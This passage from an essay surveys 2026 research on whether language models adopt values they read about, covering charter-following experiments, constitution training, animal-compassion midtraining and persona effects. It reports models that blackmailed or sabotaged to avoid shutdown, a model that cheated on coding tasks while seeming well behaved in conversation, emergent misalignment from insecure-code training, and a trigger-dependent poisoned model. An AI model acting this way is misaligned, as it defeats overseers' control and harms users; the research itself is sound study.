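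Both models then saw 8,192 example assignments where the charter and the price pointed to the same crew, so the examples fitted either motive. In a second version of the experiment, the researchers replaced 164 of these (2 per cent) with examples that favoured the motive opposite to the one in the documents. The table shows how often each model kept to the motive it had read about when the charter and the price conflicted.

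| Motive in the documents | All examples fit both motives | 2% of examples favour the opposite motive |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the charter | 90% | 13% |
| Choose the cheapest crew | 92% | 46% |

What the model read largely determined which motive it acted on, but only while nothing contradicted it. The 164 examples outweighed 190 million tokens of documents. They also made the charter model more likely to depart from the charter when following it meant giving up more. This is evidence against value adoption, since people who hold a value as their own will usually give something up for it.

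Another test came closer to isolating the effect of description. The later examples demonstrated five of the charter's clauses and left out two. Documents covering the whole charter raised obedience to the two missing clauses from 19 to 53 per cent in one model and from 26 to 37 per cent in another. Some of the documents showed clerks applying the missing clauses. When the researchers replaced those documents with ones that only described the clauses, the gain shrank in both models.

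Google DeepMind's *Synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits* reports a similar gap in Gemini 3 Flash. After training on documents about Gemini's good traits, early versions were better at naming the traits but didn't reliably show them in conversation. Training on example conversations worked more reliably, but it also taught unwanted habits. In one early attempt, the examples included many sensible requests for clarification, and the model copied the behaviour without learning when it was useful, asking for clarification even of questions like "What is 1+1?"

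Models can also learn values through practice. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) rewarded a model for showing beneficial traits in realistic scenarios. Its behaviour improved on dozens of tests, including some in areas not covered by the training. This doesn't support leakage, because the reward changed the model, rather than any description of the traits.

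### Giving reasons

Models might need to learn why a value is worth holding, which is closer to appreciative understanding. In *Claude's Constitution*, which sets out how Anthropic wants its model to behave, the company says it wants Claude to "understand and ideally agree with the reasoning" behind its rules.

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model behaves better when its training examples include reasons. Earlier Claude models had sometimes resorted to blackmail or sabotage in fictional scenarios, for example to avoid being shut down. The researchers trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts in which an AI faced a similar temptation and didn't give in. This reduced the rate of bad behaviour only from 22 to 15 per cent. When the AI in the transcripts also discussed its values and its reasons, the rate fell to about 3 per cent.

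They did equally well with a much smaller set of conversations in which the user, not the AI, faced the dilemma and the AI gave thoughtful advice, for instance to someone who could reach a reasonable goal by breaking a rule. This set had no examples of an AI resisting a temptation of its own, yet the model resisted such temptations in the tests. Simple copying doesn't explain this result, so it is the best evidence here that grasping the reasons for a value can lead a network to act on that value.

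A subtler kind of copying might explain the result. The advice demonstrated a way of reasoning, and the model reasoned in much the same way in the tests, listing its options and rejecting blackmail as manipulative. A blackmail note would have been an odd continuation of that text. The quality of the demonstrated reasoning also mattered a great deal. When the researchers skipped a final step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit the constitution better, the rate of bad behaviour was 19 per cent.

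Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution, mixed with stories about admirable AI characters. None of the stories targeted blackmail, but the blackmail rate fell from 65 to 19 per cent. In further experiments, the benefits of the constitution documents lasted through reinforcement learning. Models that recalled the constitution better also tended to blackmail less. But the models had trained on different amounts of text, and more text could have improved both recall and behaviour, so this correlation doesn't establish that knowledge produced the good behaviour.

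These results look much better than those of Baines and colleagues. One likely reason is that Anthropic's later training pulled in the same direction as the documents, while the 164 examples pulled against them. Baines and colleagues also accept that the leading companies probably have better methods than the public ones their study used.

### Compassion that wears off

In *Alignment midtraining for animals*, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) studied compassion for animals, a value that developers rarely train for. They trained a small Llama model on about 3,000 documents on the subject, written as institutional reports and policy papers. The documents described organizations getting better results by considering animal welfare, and claimed that helpful, harmless and honest AI systems naturally develop empathy for other creatures. They contained no instructions telling the model to care about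 animals.

The model trained on descriptions of compassion scored 77 per cent on a test of compassionate reasoning, compared with 40 per cent for a model trained on questions and compassionate answers. The first model also learned from far more text on the subject, about 5.1 million tokens compared with 0.19 million, which may explain some or all of the difference. Its advantage disappeared after training on 5,000 unrelated examples.

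The kind of later training matters. In *Helpfulness Hurts*, Seawell, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) started with a model trained on similar documents, then trained one copy on 5,000 examples of general helpfulness and another on 5,000 examples of computer code. The original model scored 60.2 per cent on English questions about animals. The copy trained on helpfulness scored 35.7 per cent, and the copy trained on code scored 65.2 per cent, which was not significantly different from the original. The gap between the two copies also appeared in other languages, although all the later training was in English.

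Seawell and colleagues suggest that code interferes less because it has little in common with moral advice. Answering everyday questions uses more of the same parts of the network, and users seldom ask an assistant to consider animals. However, the test gives marks for raising particular moral considerations. If the helpfulness examples also taught the model to answer briefly, it could have lost marks without becoming less compassionate.

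Training on code did not always protect compassion. When the researchers used reinforcement learning, the copy trained on code scored 30.3 per cent on the full set of questions in all languages, and the helpfulness copy scored 15.4 per cent. Both scored well below the original model, whose English and non-English scores average about 44 per cent.

### Stated and enacted values

A model may endorse a value in conversation but choose actions that don't reflect it. In *Knowing But Not Doing*, Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026) measured this gap in ten leading models and 47 Americans. All of them completed a standard questionnaire about ten basic values, such as security, achievement and benevolence, and chose between actions that each reflected a different value in dilemmas based on Reddit posts.

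Stated values correlated with the values reflected in choices at about 0.3 for the models and 0.4 for the people. They accounted for only about 10 per cent of the variation in the models' choices and 17 per cent in the people's. Some of the gap may come from poor measurement, since people gave the same answer to a repeated dilemma only 69 per cent of the time. The choices were also hypothetical. Even so, the result is a reason not to treat what a model says about its values as evidence of how it will act.

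The charter experiment shows the gap more clearly. The model that followed the charter 13 per cent of the time still knew its clauses. In conversation, it said it preferred rules to profit about as often as the model that followed the charter 90 per cent of the time. In a version with reinforcement learning, the model sometimes quoted the charter word for word in its reasoning, then chose the cheapest crew. Baines and colleagues couldn't tell whether it had forgotten some of the rules or was ignoring them. The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie* describes an Anthropic model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks. After corrective training, it appeared well behaved in conversation but still misbehaved when programming.

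Huang and colleagues also tested what models do with a value that appears only in a prompt. They told four models to choose the action that best reflected a particular value, and the models succeeded 88.7 per cent of the time on average. When they told the models to answer as a person who held that value, accuracy fell slightly, by at most 6.6 per cent. The researchers emphasize the fall, but the high accuracy matters at least as much, because it means the same network could act on any of ten competing values when given a one-line instruction.

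The effect ends with the conversation, so it isn't value adoption, but training can make such behaviour last. To produce their better transcripts, Kutasov and colleagues instructed a model to think carefully about ethics and recorded its answers. They then deleted the instruction and trained on what remained, so the model learned to give such answers without the instruction.

### Leakage, imitation or a role

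Pretraining teaches a network to predict text that expresses many different values, including those of saints, swindlers and dictators. Something other than understanding must determine which of these values the network acts on, because if understanding a value were enough to make the network adopt it, the network would adopt them all, including those that contradict each other.

Owain Evans, who directs the research group TruthfulAI, thinks it is usually the character the model is playing. In an interview with Qureshi (2026), he describes training a well-behaved model to write computer code with hidden security flaws. The model also became deceptive, gave malicious advice and sometimes praised the Nazis. Evans's explanation, which he says is incomplete, is that human writing contains few characters who sabotage code but are otherwise kind and honest. A generally malicious character is more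 likely to have written the flawed code, so the model shifts towards that character.

Another of his team's experiments is especially hard to explain by leakage. The researchers trained a model on 90 harmless facts about tastes and biography, such as a favourite composer, that together pointed to Adolf Hitler but left out his name and politics. Afterwards the model called itself Hitler and expressed his political views. It must have learned about those views earlier, since the new training didn't contain them, and it had not acted on them before. Its understanding of Hitler's values had hardly changed, but it now treated them as the values of the character it was playing.

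*The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) similarly treats post-training as selecting a helpful assistant from the many characters a pretrained model can simulate. *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026) found that when training on one subject gives a model an unsafe or flattering character, that character often spreads to other subjects in a regular pattern.

This account would also explain several of the reading experiments. The documents that changed behaviour were mostly about AI systems, often Claude or Gemini by name, so they described the character the model was supposed to be. Kutasov and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse in a fictional scenario when the AI in it wasn't named Claude. Even after training on the constitution, models answered differently when asked what Claude thinks than when asked what "you" think, so they had learned the character's values without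 fully identifying with the character.

Some changes in a network's preferences don't involve a role. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) studied reward models, which stand in for human raters. Among one-word answers naming the greatest thing ever, a reward model built on Google's Gemma scored variations of "Love" highest, while one built on Meta's Llama favored "Freedom". The same developer had trained both on the same human preferences. The underlying language models were already more likely to write those words, so this looks like a tendency in prediction that training on people's preferences didn't remove.

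Preferences can spread even through text that contains nothing to understand. Evans's team taught a model to prefer owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They removed any numbers associated with owls and trained a second model on the rest. The second model came to prefer owls too. The effect was strongest when both models had started from the same network.

The evidence supports roles and imitation much better than leakage. The advice experiment is consistent with a weaker version of leakage, in which learning the reasons for a value helps a model that is already playing a decent character to act well in new situations. The experiment doesn't show that understanding a value would lead a model to adopt it regardless of the character it was playing.

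A role could still amount to value adoption if the model never stopped playing it. Evans currently guesses that most of what sophisticated models do comes from such roles rather than from a hidden agent with its own aims. But a model can also play a role only in certain settings. His team trained a model on recipes that were normal unless they involved seafood, when they included something poisonous. The model suggested freelancing when asked how to make money quickly, but suggested stealing cargo from ships when asked how to do so in the maritime industry.
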